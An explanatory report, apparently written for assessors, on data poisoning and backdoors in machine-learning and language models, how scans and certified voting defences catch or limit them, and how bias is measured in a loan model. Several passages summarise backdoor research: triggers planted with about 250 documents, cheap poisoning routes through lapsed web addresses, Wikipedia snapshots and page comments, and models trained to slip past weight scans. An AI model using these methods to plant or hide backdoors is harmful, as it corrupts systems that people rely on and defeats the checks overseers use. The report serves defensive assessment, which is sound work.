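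The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team counted a perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the actual increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

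Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples strongly affected the attack's success, but raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Training on clean documents may also do little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger, because those documents do not contain it.

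The experiments leave many questions unanswered. Gibberish is harmless and probably easy to learn, and the largest models in use today have far more than 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

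### Later experiments on the number of records

Work from 2026 supports the idea that numbers matter more than percentages, but not the number 250. Hu and colleagues tried to make models that operate a computer carry out a harmful action, and they put every model through the usual later training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents the attack success rate was zero in all five runs. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text, roughly 500,000 documents, gave 92.7 per cent for a model of 4 billion parameters. (That figure counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the action. For a single attempt the rate was 50.9 per cent.)

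Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and none did below 750. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91 per cent with only 90 poisoned samples, using another kind of trigger. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent for the same number of poisoned examples, depending on which ones the researchers selected. An assessor therefore cannot treat 250, or any other count, as a safe limit, or tell from the count alone whether the lender's 100 planted records would be enough to create a backdoor.

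Adding clean data is not a reliable remedy either. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, suggests outnumbering a small set of poisoned examples with clean ones so that the model "forgets" them. But in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was the feature that mattered.

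Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over another, with no trigger. After later training on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one roughly ten times larger kept under 15 per cent. The two teams planted different behaviours, and neither tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the largest models.

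### Poisoned data from the web

An attacker still has to get documents into the training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this could be cheap for data from the web. Some large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and the owners of some addresses had let them lapse. Whoever bought a lapsed address controlled what later users of the list would download from it. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker could often buy enough control for effective poisoning for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. The guidance also says that Wikipedia published copies of itself at predictable times, so an attacker's edits made just beforehand could enter a copy before anyone corrected them. This could have affected up to 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia.

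The agencies recommend that curators publish a hash for each item, a short code calculated from its contents, so that users can detect later changes. Hashes don't help with freshly crawled pages, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies also advise sites such as Wikipedia to randomise the order in which they copy pages, or to hold edits for review before copying. Their advice does not show that curators have adopted any of these measures. In May 2025 the agencies still described both poisoning methods as viable threats.

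Graf and colleagues examined another route, public comments on web pages, using saved copies to avoid harming real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could get comments into the training data through about 0.13 per cent of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments. Graf and colleagues also found that having a model rewrite the text before training removed gibberish of the kind Souly's team used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

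In all of this work, researchers poisoned their own models, simulated an attack or measured an opportunity for one. The results are good evidence of what attackers could do, but they do not show how often attackers do it. The lender's own file did not come from the web, so the lender is mainly exposed to these methods through the language model it might buy. For a purchased model, the agencies advise asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material, but this would not cover poison the supplier failed to notice.

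## How protection against poisoning is tested

An assessor can find out how easily someone could have tampered with a model and look for traces of tampering, but can rarely prove that nobody did it. The lender already runs two quality checks, an accuracy test and a random audit of records, but neither is much use against a careful attacker.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the attacker's trigger is an unusual loan purpose, "marine upholstery", and the poisoned model approves every application that states it. The lender tests the model on 2,000 held-back applications. If one genuine applicant in a million states that purpose, the chance that any of the 2,000 does is about 0.2 per cent. The model handles all other applications normally, so its accuracy hardly changes.

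*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors worked in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases on two standard collections of small images. On handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. On pictures of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a simple model with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

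The test data may be contaminated too. If the attacker's records were in the database before the lender set aside its test data, some of them will be in that data. They carry the trigger and the label the attacker wanted, so the poisoned model's approvals of them count as correct.

Clumsy backdoors sometimes show up in broader testing. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe backdooring a few hundred language models. Scores on three common benchmarks barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. The models also became easier to talk into giving harmful answers, even without the trigger. The researchers doubt that anyone would deploy models with these side effects, so the main concern is backdoors that don't cause them.

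### What a random audit can find

The loan officer's audit covered 400 of the 10,000 records. The chance that such a sample contains at least one of the 100 planted records is

$$1-\binom{9900}{400}\Big/\binom{10000}{400}\;\approx\;0.98$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain none. But 98 per cent is only the chance that a planted record crosses the officer's desk. If the officer recognises one planted record in ten, each of the 100 has a 4 per cent chance of being in the sample and a 0.4 per cent chance of being caught. The chance of catching any of them is then about 33 per cent.

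Random sampling is far less likely to find poisoned documents in a language model's training text. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model. If 100 million documents included 250 planted ones, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. Auditors would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

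Yet a sample of 10,000 documents is enough to judge quality. If 3 per cent of the documents in a collection are faulty, the sample estimates that rate to within about a third of a percentage point, whether the collection holds one million documents or 100 million, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample. But a backdoor may depend on a fixed number of records, which get harder to find as the collection grows.

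An auditor can do better than random sampling by choosing which records to check, for instance every record that arrived through one broker last spring. This requires knowing where each record came from.

### Provenance controls

The NSA guidance describes a chain of controls against poisoning. The curator signs the original dataset with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Anyone who later changes a record signs the change. The database stores the new version as a separate entry in a log that can be added to but not overwritten. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database.

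An assessor can test these controls directly by altering a single record in a test copy of the data and checking whether training stops. They can also pick twenty records and ask for their full history.

The controls would reveal different things about the 100 planted records depending on how they got in. If the attacker edited old applications in the database, the hashes no longer match and the developer learns of it. If the attacker filed false applications through the lender's website, every hash matches, because the records have not changed since they arrived. The log still helps in that case once someone suspects one record, because it shows what else came from the same account or in the same week. An insider with a valid key is harder to catch, although the log would at least record a name with the changes.

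For crawled web pages, which have no trusted original, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. (This would also throw out a great deal of genuine material that appears only once.)

### Anomaly detection in the training data

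Anomaly detection looks for planted records by their contents. One version represents each record as a point, with similar records close together, and flags points far from their neighbours. Other versions flag records that are very improbable under a statistical model of the data.

The agencies recommend such screening before training but give no detection rates, and they call filtering data for large general-purpose models a "best-effort endeavor". An assessor should therefore ask the developer what share of planted records the detector flags and what share of genuine records it flags by mistake.

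Suppose the detector flags 80 per cent of planted records and 5 per cent of genuine ones. In the lender's file it flags 80 of the 100 planted records and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About one flagged record in seven is planted, and staff could recheck all 575 in a few weeks. With 250 planted documents among 100 million, the same detector flags 200 planted documents and about five million genuine ones, which is too many to recheck by hand. Only about one in 25,000 of the flagged documents is planted.

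The developer can only measure the first number by planting poisoned records, so the result applies only to that kind of poison. Gibberish stands out from ordinary text, but a plausible loan application with a plausible label may not stand out from genuine applications. Uncommon genuine records do stand out, including many from group B, so deleting everything the detector flags can harm that group.

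### Trial attacks

In a trial attack, testers poison a model themselves. They copy the training pipeline, meaning the whole sequence from raw records to finished model, add records with a trigger of their choice to the copied data, and train. Then they add the trigger to a set of test cases and measure the attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), which studies data in rows and columns like the lender's, gives the formula:

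$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\big(f_\theta(\hat x_j)=y_t\big)$$

Here *m* is the number of test cases with the trigger, *x̂<sub>j</sub>* is one of them, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the answer the attacker wants, and 𝕀 is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The testers also compare the model's accuracy on clean cases with that of an unpoisoned model, since an attack that ruins the model would be noticed.

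The test cases for the loan model should all be applications that deserve refusal, because otherwise the testers would count approvals that the model would have given anyway as successes for the attack. In a hypothetical test of 500 such applications, all asking for money for marine upholstery, a model trained with 100 of the testers' planted records approves 430, a success rate of 86 per cent. A model trained without those records approves 20, or 4 per cent, so the planted records account for nearly all of the approvals.

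The testers can then switch on the lender's defences and repeat the attack. If the anomaly detector removes most of the planted records and the success rate falls to about 4 per cent, the detector works against this attack. *Pick Your Poison* found that the choice of poisoned examples can decide whether an attack works, so a single failure may only mean that the testers chose badly. They should repeat the test with different numbers and selections of records, and design some attacks with full knowledge of the detector, as a serious attacker would.

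Even thorough trials test the pipeline, not the data now in it. A vulnerable pipeline may never have been attacked, and one that withstood twenty attacks may fail against the next. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing", but the standard's introduction says it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Few companies can afford to train a large language model repeatedly for testing, so testers have to use smaller versions, which may be more or less vulnerable than the full model.

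### Scanning a finished model

If the lender buys a language model, it probably cannot see the training data or copy the pipeline, but it can still scan the model for hidden behaviour. The largest public effort to develop such scans was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it, which is quick but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better in the programme's competitions but takes much more computing.

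A detector that does well in one of these competitions can do badly on other models. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test used 12 models, six of them clean. Every backdoor in the test had a success rate above 95 per cent. When the programme's evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst score was close to random guessing. A backdoor that works only half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once, for example by applying for a loan again.

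TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms over flaws that nobody had planted. For example, a clean image model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and a patch of grass then acts much like a trigger.

Later work has concentrated on language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples:

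1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. Often this includes pieces of the poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question and to make its output less varied.
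4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers drastically.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few clean models the false-alarm rate could be as high as 23 per cent (the upper end of the Wilson interval). The team had also made nearly all the backdoored models itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model the lender can only access over the internet, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

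Leakage may be rarer with subtler triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor reacted to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured false alarms on many more clean models. A script compares an updated model's weights with those of the trusted original and produces a one-page list of the words the update affects most. A commercial language model reads this list and a description of what the update was supposed to change, then decides whether the update does anything else of concern. The hidden behaviour in this study made generated code send its web requests to the wrong address.

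This method caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. But it caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-ons that many developers train instead of the full model. A check that needed little compute ran both models on six example tasks and compared their outputs. It caught 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut also could not show that the language model outperformed a simple rule applied to the same page.

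Bulut also reports that Zeng and colleagues asked two leading AI models to audit language models in which a few parameters had been edited to plant a backdoor. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the models.

| Scan | Hidden behaviour | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Repeats a fixed phrase | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, from weights, adapters excluded | Sends requests to the wrong address | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
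| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Planted by editing a few neurons | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, no verdict on the other 102 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Planted by editing a few neurons | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |

GPT-6 Astra raised only one false alarm, but it never declared any of the 103 models clean. An assessor would therefore learn something only when it raised an alarm.

Even a 2.2 per cent false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and a scan of 100,000 models has Bulut's rates. The scan flags 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of the alarms are real. A flagged model therefore needs further investigation before anyone accuses its supplier.

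Researchers disagree about whether a general scan for backdoors is possible. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because ordinary models are full of harmless behaviour that resembles a backdoor. The words "Respond Spanish:", for example, reliably switch a model's language, so a search for any trigger will find many harmless ones. Even when the researchers knew the attacker's aim, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42 per cent of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. However, its last step uses one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so someone still had to decide in advance what bad behaviour would look like. Hughes and colleagues therefore seem mostly right that a defender needs to know what the attacker wants.

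Backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker knows how the scan works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a weight scan that named a word from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. When Khilar trained models to keep the scan's statistic low, the scan no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. Khilar points out that these proofs do not cover attackers who can only plant training data.

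### Certified defences through partition and voting

Certified defences provably limit the effect that a given number of planted records can have, without trying to detect them. The standard method is Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). A developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the majority vote as the prediction. A hash of each record's contents determines its part, so each planted record affects only one model.

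Suppose the lender trains 51 models in this way, and they vote 36 to 15 to refuse an applicant. At worst, each inserted record turns one vote from "refuse" to "approve". Ten records could change the result to 26 to 25, still a refusal. It would take an eleventh to reverse it. In general, with two possible answers and an odd number of models, a prediction withstands

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

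insertions, where *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the winning and losing answers and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof holds however cleverly the attacker writes the records. It covers deletions as well, so if up to ten records now in the file are planted, the applicant would have received the same answer without them. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new contents may send it to a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only five altered records.

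The certificate guarantees only that the vote is stable, and a stable vote can still be wrong. If past loan officers were prejudiced, all 51 models may repeat the prejudice, and their unanimous wrong answer will have the strongest guarantee. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases where the vote is correct and a given number of planted records could not change it. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions in the training data.

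The method reduces accuracy because each of the lender's models learns from about 196 records instead of 10,000. Voting makes up for some of this loss, but usually not all of it. Training need not take much longer in total, since each record goes to only one model, but the lender has to store 51 models and run all of them for every application. This takes little storage and computing power for a small loan model, but for a large language model it would mean running dozens of large models, each trained on a small fraction of the text.

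Protection against more planted records requires more models. To withstand the 100 planted records in its file, the lender would need at least 201 models and a unanimous vote, and each model would have about 50 records to learn from. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting defences assume that planted records are a small share of the dataset.

Later versions improve the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the parts overlap in a controlled way. If each record went to three models, the lender would train 153 models of the same size as before, which would take three times as much computation. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers, which raised certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 percentage points.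 This would not help the lender, whose model has only two possible answers. There may not be much more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

The guarantee may well be weaker for group B. Each of the 51 models would be trained on data from about 20 applicants from that group, against about 175 from group A. With so few examples, the models are likely to disagree more often, and a close vote gives only a weak guarantee. For example, a decision by 28 to 23 withstands only two insertions. Certified accuracy over a whole test set would not show this difference, so the lender would have to report the figure for each group separately.

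## Bias and how it is measured

Assessors look for bias by comparing a model's results across groups. The word "bias" has several meanings, and a model can be biased in one sense but not in the others.

### Statistical bias, unequal treatment and unlawful discrimination

Statistical bias is systematic error, which does not average out over many cases. If the lender's model overestimated every applicant's chance of repaying by five percentage points, it would be statistically biased, but the error would be the same for group A and group B.

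Unequal treatment means that decisions or mistakes differ between groups, which can happen without any statistical error. A 2004 EU directive let member states permit different insurance premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption with effect from 21 December 2012, according to *CJEU*, a case summary page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits*, a note in the *German Law Journal*, reads the judgment as a finding of direct sex discrimination that nothing can justify. A premium could therefore be unlawful even if the statistics behind it were right.

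Unequal results can also be lawful. American lawyers speak of "disparate impact" when a rule disadvantages a protected group without mentioning that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain that the law forbids only unjustified disparities of this kind. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out many Black employees and had little to do with the work. The same disparity would have been legal if the job had needed a diploma.

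An assessor can measure a gap between groups, but whether the gap is unlawful is a question for lawyers, and the answer can change with the law. For decades, US rules on credit discrimination contained an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for an unjustified disparity even if it had not intended one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the change took effect on 21 July and that four organisations are challenging it in court, with deadlines for written arguments running until January 2027.

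### Bias in data and bias in outputs

Data can be biased by which people they include. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe commercial image programs that had difficulty recognising the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because common training collections contained few dark-skinned faces. Data can also be biased by how outcomes are recorded. US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained to predict arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

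Bias in outputs is a difference in what the finished model does, and it can occur even when the data represent every group in the right proportion. Group B makes up about 10 per cent of both the lender's genuine training records and its new applicants. The model may still do worse for group B, because 1,000 examples may be too few or because the recorded facts predict repayment less well for that group.

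A bank can also produce biased risk scores by leaving out relevant information. Suppose it judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that its scores could be accurate on average for each neighbourhood, yet the bank would refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in American banking.

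Omitting group membership from a model's inputs does not reliably prevent bias. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a model can often infer someone's group from other data. The omission can even cause unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with a comparable record, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

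### Four fairness measures

Suppose the lender's model now decides 1,000 new applications:

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would not repay, approved | Would not repay, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 120 | 60 | 240 | 900 |
| Group B | 42 | 18 | 3 | 37 | 100 |

The model is right for 80 per cent of applicants in group A and 79 per cent in group B, so, judged by accuracy, it treats the groups almost equally. The common fairness measures compare more specific rates. In the formulas, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and *G* is the applicant's group. Each measure requires the quantity in its formula to be the same for every group *g*.

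| Measure | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | $P(\hat Y=1\mid G=g)$ | 60% | 45% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among those who would repay | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=g)$ | 80% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | Approval rate among those who would repay, and among those who would not | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=g)$ for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0 | 80% and 20% | 70% and 7.5% |
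| Predictive parity | Repayment rate among the approved | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,G=g)$ | 88.9% | 93.3% |

The model fails all four. Its approval rate for group B is 75 per cent of the rate for group A, so it also fails the "80 per cent rule", a threshold from American discrimination law that some researchers use as a looser form of demographic parity.

A real lender could not fill in this whole table from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates and, once the loans have ended, the repayment rate among approved applicants. It would have to estimate the missing outcomes to measure equal opportunity and equalised odds, or lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse.

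### Why the measures conflict

A lender might hope to fix all four gaps at once, but usually it cannot. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a formula that links the rates within any group. In the terms of the loan example it reads

$$F=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot T$$

where *p* is the share of the group that would repay (the base rate), *V* is the repayment rate among the approved, *T* is the approval rate among those who would repay, and *F* is the approval rate among those who would not. For group A, two-thirds would repay, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is 2. For group B, the share is 60 per cent and *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.5. If *V* and *T* are the same for both groups, *F* has to differ.

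The conflict appears when the lender tries to bring group B into line with group A:

| Group B's results if the lender equalises | Approved, of 60 who would repay | Approved, of 40 who would not | Approval rate | Repayment among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 48 | 6 | 54% | 88.9% |
| Equalised odds | 48 | 8 | 56% | 85.7% |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | 48 | 12 | 60% | 80% |
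| *Group A, for comparison* | *80%* | *20%* | *60%* | *88.9%* |

In every version the model approves 80 per cent of the people in group B who would repay. Of the 40 who would not, it approves six under predictive parity, eight under equalised odds and twelve under demographic parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a score between 0 and 1. Such a score is calibrated if it means what it appears to mean in each group, so that 80 per cent of the people with a score of 0.8 repay. A group's average score then equals its base rate, *p<sub>g</sub>*. Now suppose that those who would repay have the same average score *u* in both groups, and those who would not have the same average score *v*. For each group,

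$$p_g\,u+(1-p_g)\,v=p_g$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (*p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*)(*u* − *v*) = *p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*. If the base rates differ, *u* − *v* must be 1, which is possible only if everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two situations approximately holds.

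The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants who were not rearrested. COMPAS's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were true, and in the data 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false alarm rates while keeping predictive parity would require COMPAS to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's figures.

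*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that equalised odds stays the same if only the base rates change, while predictive parity can change. For example, suppose a recession cut the share of group B that would repay from 60 to 50 per cent, and the model still approved 70 per cent of those who would repay and 7.5 per cent of those who would not. Repayment among the approved would fall from 93.3 to about 90 per cent, and the approval rate would fall from 45 to about 39 per cent.

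### Which measure to prefer

Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity because it would allow a lender to approve qualified applicants from group A and unqualified ones from group B, as long as the approval rates matched. It would also forbid a perfect model, which would approve 66.7 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B in the example. They prefer equalised odds or equal opportunity. If a model predicts poorly for one group, these measures make the lender bear more of the cost, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group.

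Chouldechova also considers error rates important. If a high-risk score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended receive that penalty more often in the group with more false alarms. In at least some cases, she would therefore give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects that using different cut-offs for different groups treats equally risky people differently. He imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall, where the organisers know only each person's stride length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. But more men are tall, so the organisers might wrongly exclude 50 per cent of the men who would fit and only 20 per cent of the women who would. They have not overestimated any man's height relative to a woman's. To equalise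 these false positive rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride. Long concludes that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, whereas calibration is necessary once the cut-offs are appropriate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also favour a single cut-off, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available. They do not think calibration is enough, since the bank that looked only at neighbourhoods could pass that test. They allow exceptions, such as a bank that might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

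It is difficult to tell from repayment rates alone whether a lender uses a single cut-off. Approved applicants from group B repay more often than those from group A, 93.3 against 88.9 per cent. This might mean that group B faces a stricter cut-off, but the same gap could arise if everyone needed a 75 per cent chance of repaying and more of group A's approved applicants were only just above that level. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe this problem in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that it could make such comparisons misleading in practice.

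Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to remove the conflict between fairness measures instead of choosing one measure over another. They adjust the data to approximate a fair world in which group membership has no causal effect on repayment, so base rates are equal and the measures agree. This rests on the moral assumption that group differences in repayment come entirely from past discrimination and flawed data collection. Even if that is true, the lender still has to collect its loans in the actual world, where past discrimination may have left some applicants less able to repay.

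The choice of measure depends largely on whose interests the assessment should protect. Equal opportunity matters most to applicants who would repay and fear being wrongly refused, while predictive parity concerns what the lender can infer from an approval. An assessor should report the underlying rates for each group and ask the lender to justify the measure it chose.

### Sampling error in small groups

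Hardt and colleagues deliberately set sampling error aside, but an assessor with 100 applicants from group B cannot. The 95 per cent margin on the 10-point gap among those who would repay is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{600}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{60}}\;\approx\;0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 22 points against group B to 2 points in its favour, so the test does not establish that the model is worse at recognising good applicants from group B. It does not establish that the model treats them equally either.

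The 15-point gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the ratio of 0.75 has a range of roughly 0.60 to 0.94, which includes the 0.80 threshold. The difference in repayment among approved applicants amounts to only two people, since three from group B would default, compared with five at group A's rate.

Nearly all the uncertainty about the 10-point gap comes from the 60 people in group B who would repay. To cut the margin of error to 5 points, the lender would need about 5,800 applicants in the same proportions. It could get the same precision by keeping the 900 from group A and testing about 910 from group B.

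### How wrong labels distort the measures

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all compare the model's decisions with true outcomes, so wrong labels in the test data can distort them. The lender's audit did not establish whether group B has more wrong labels. Suppose that 10 of the 18 good applicants from group B whom the model refused are wrongly labelled in the test data as people who would not repay. Only 50 applicants from group B are then labelled as people who would repay, and the model approved 42 of them, or 84 per cent. Group B appears to do better than group A, although the model has not changed. This can easily happen if the loan officers whose decisions trained the model also labelled the test data.

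Errors in approved applicants' records distort predictive parity instead. If the lender credited payments from three group B borrowers to the wrong accounts and recorded those borrowers as defaulters, group B's repayment rate would drop from 93.3 to 86.7 per cent, below group A's.

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which equalised odds and equal false positive rates were less affected by wrong labels than equal opportunity and demographic parity. The first example partly fits this finding, since the errors changed group B's approval rate among good applicants by 14 points, but its approval rate among the others only from 7.5 to 6 per cent. Approval rates, which demographic parity compares, do not depend on the test labels, but wrong labels in the training data can still change whom the model approves.

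Outside lending, the true outcome may be unobservable. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her COMPAS analysis, which relied on recorded reoffending. US police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, according to the 2015 statistics. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test based on these records may mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, but note that developers often predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers consider less prone to this error. Similarly, a lender can test its model against actual repayment instead of an officer's opinion that someone was "creditworthy".

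### Bias tests for language models

A language model does many jobs and answers in free text, so an assessor may have no single decision to compare between groups. One common test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), contains 58,492 examples in 11 categories, including age, gender and religion, according to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026). A question of this type might describe a 24-year-old and a 78-year-old in a bank and ask which of them could not use the app. The text does not settle this, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the younger customer had forgotten his password. The model should then name him, even though this goes against the stereotype.

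*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score for the ambiguous questions:

$$B=100\,(1-a)(2r-1)$$

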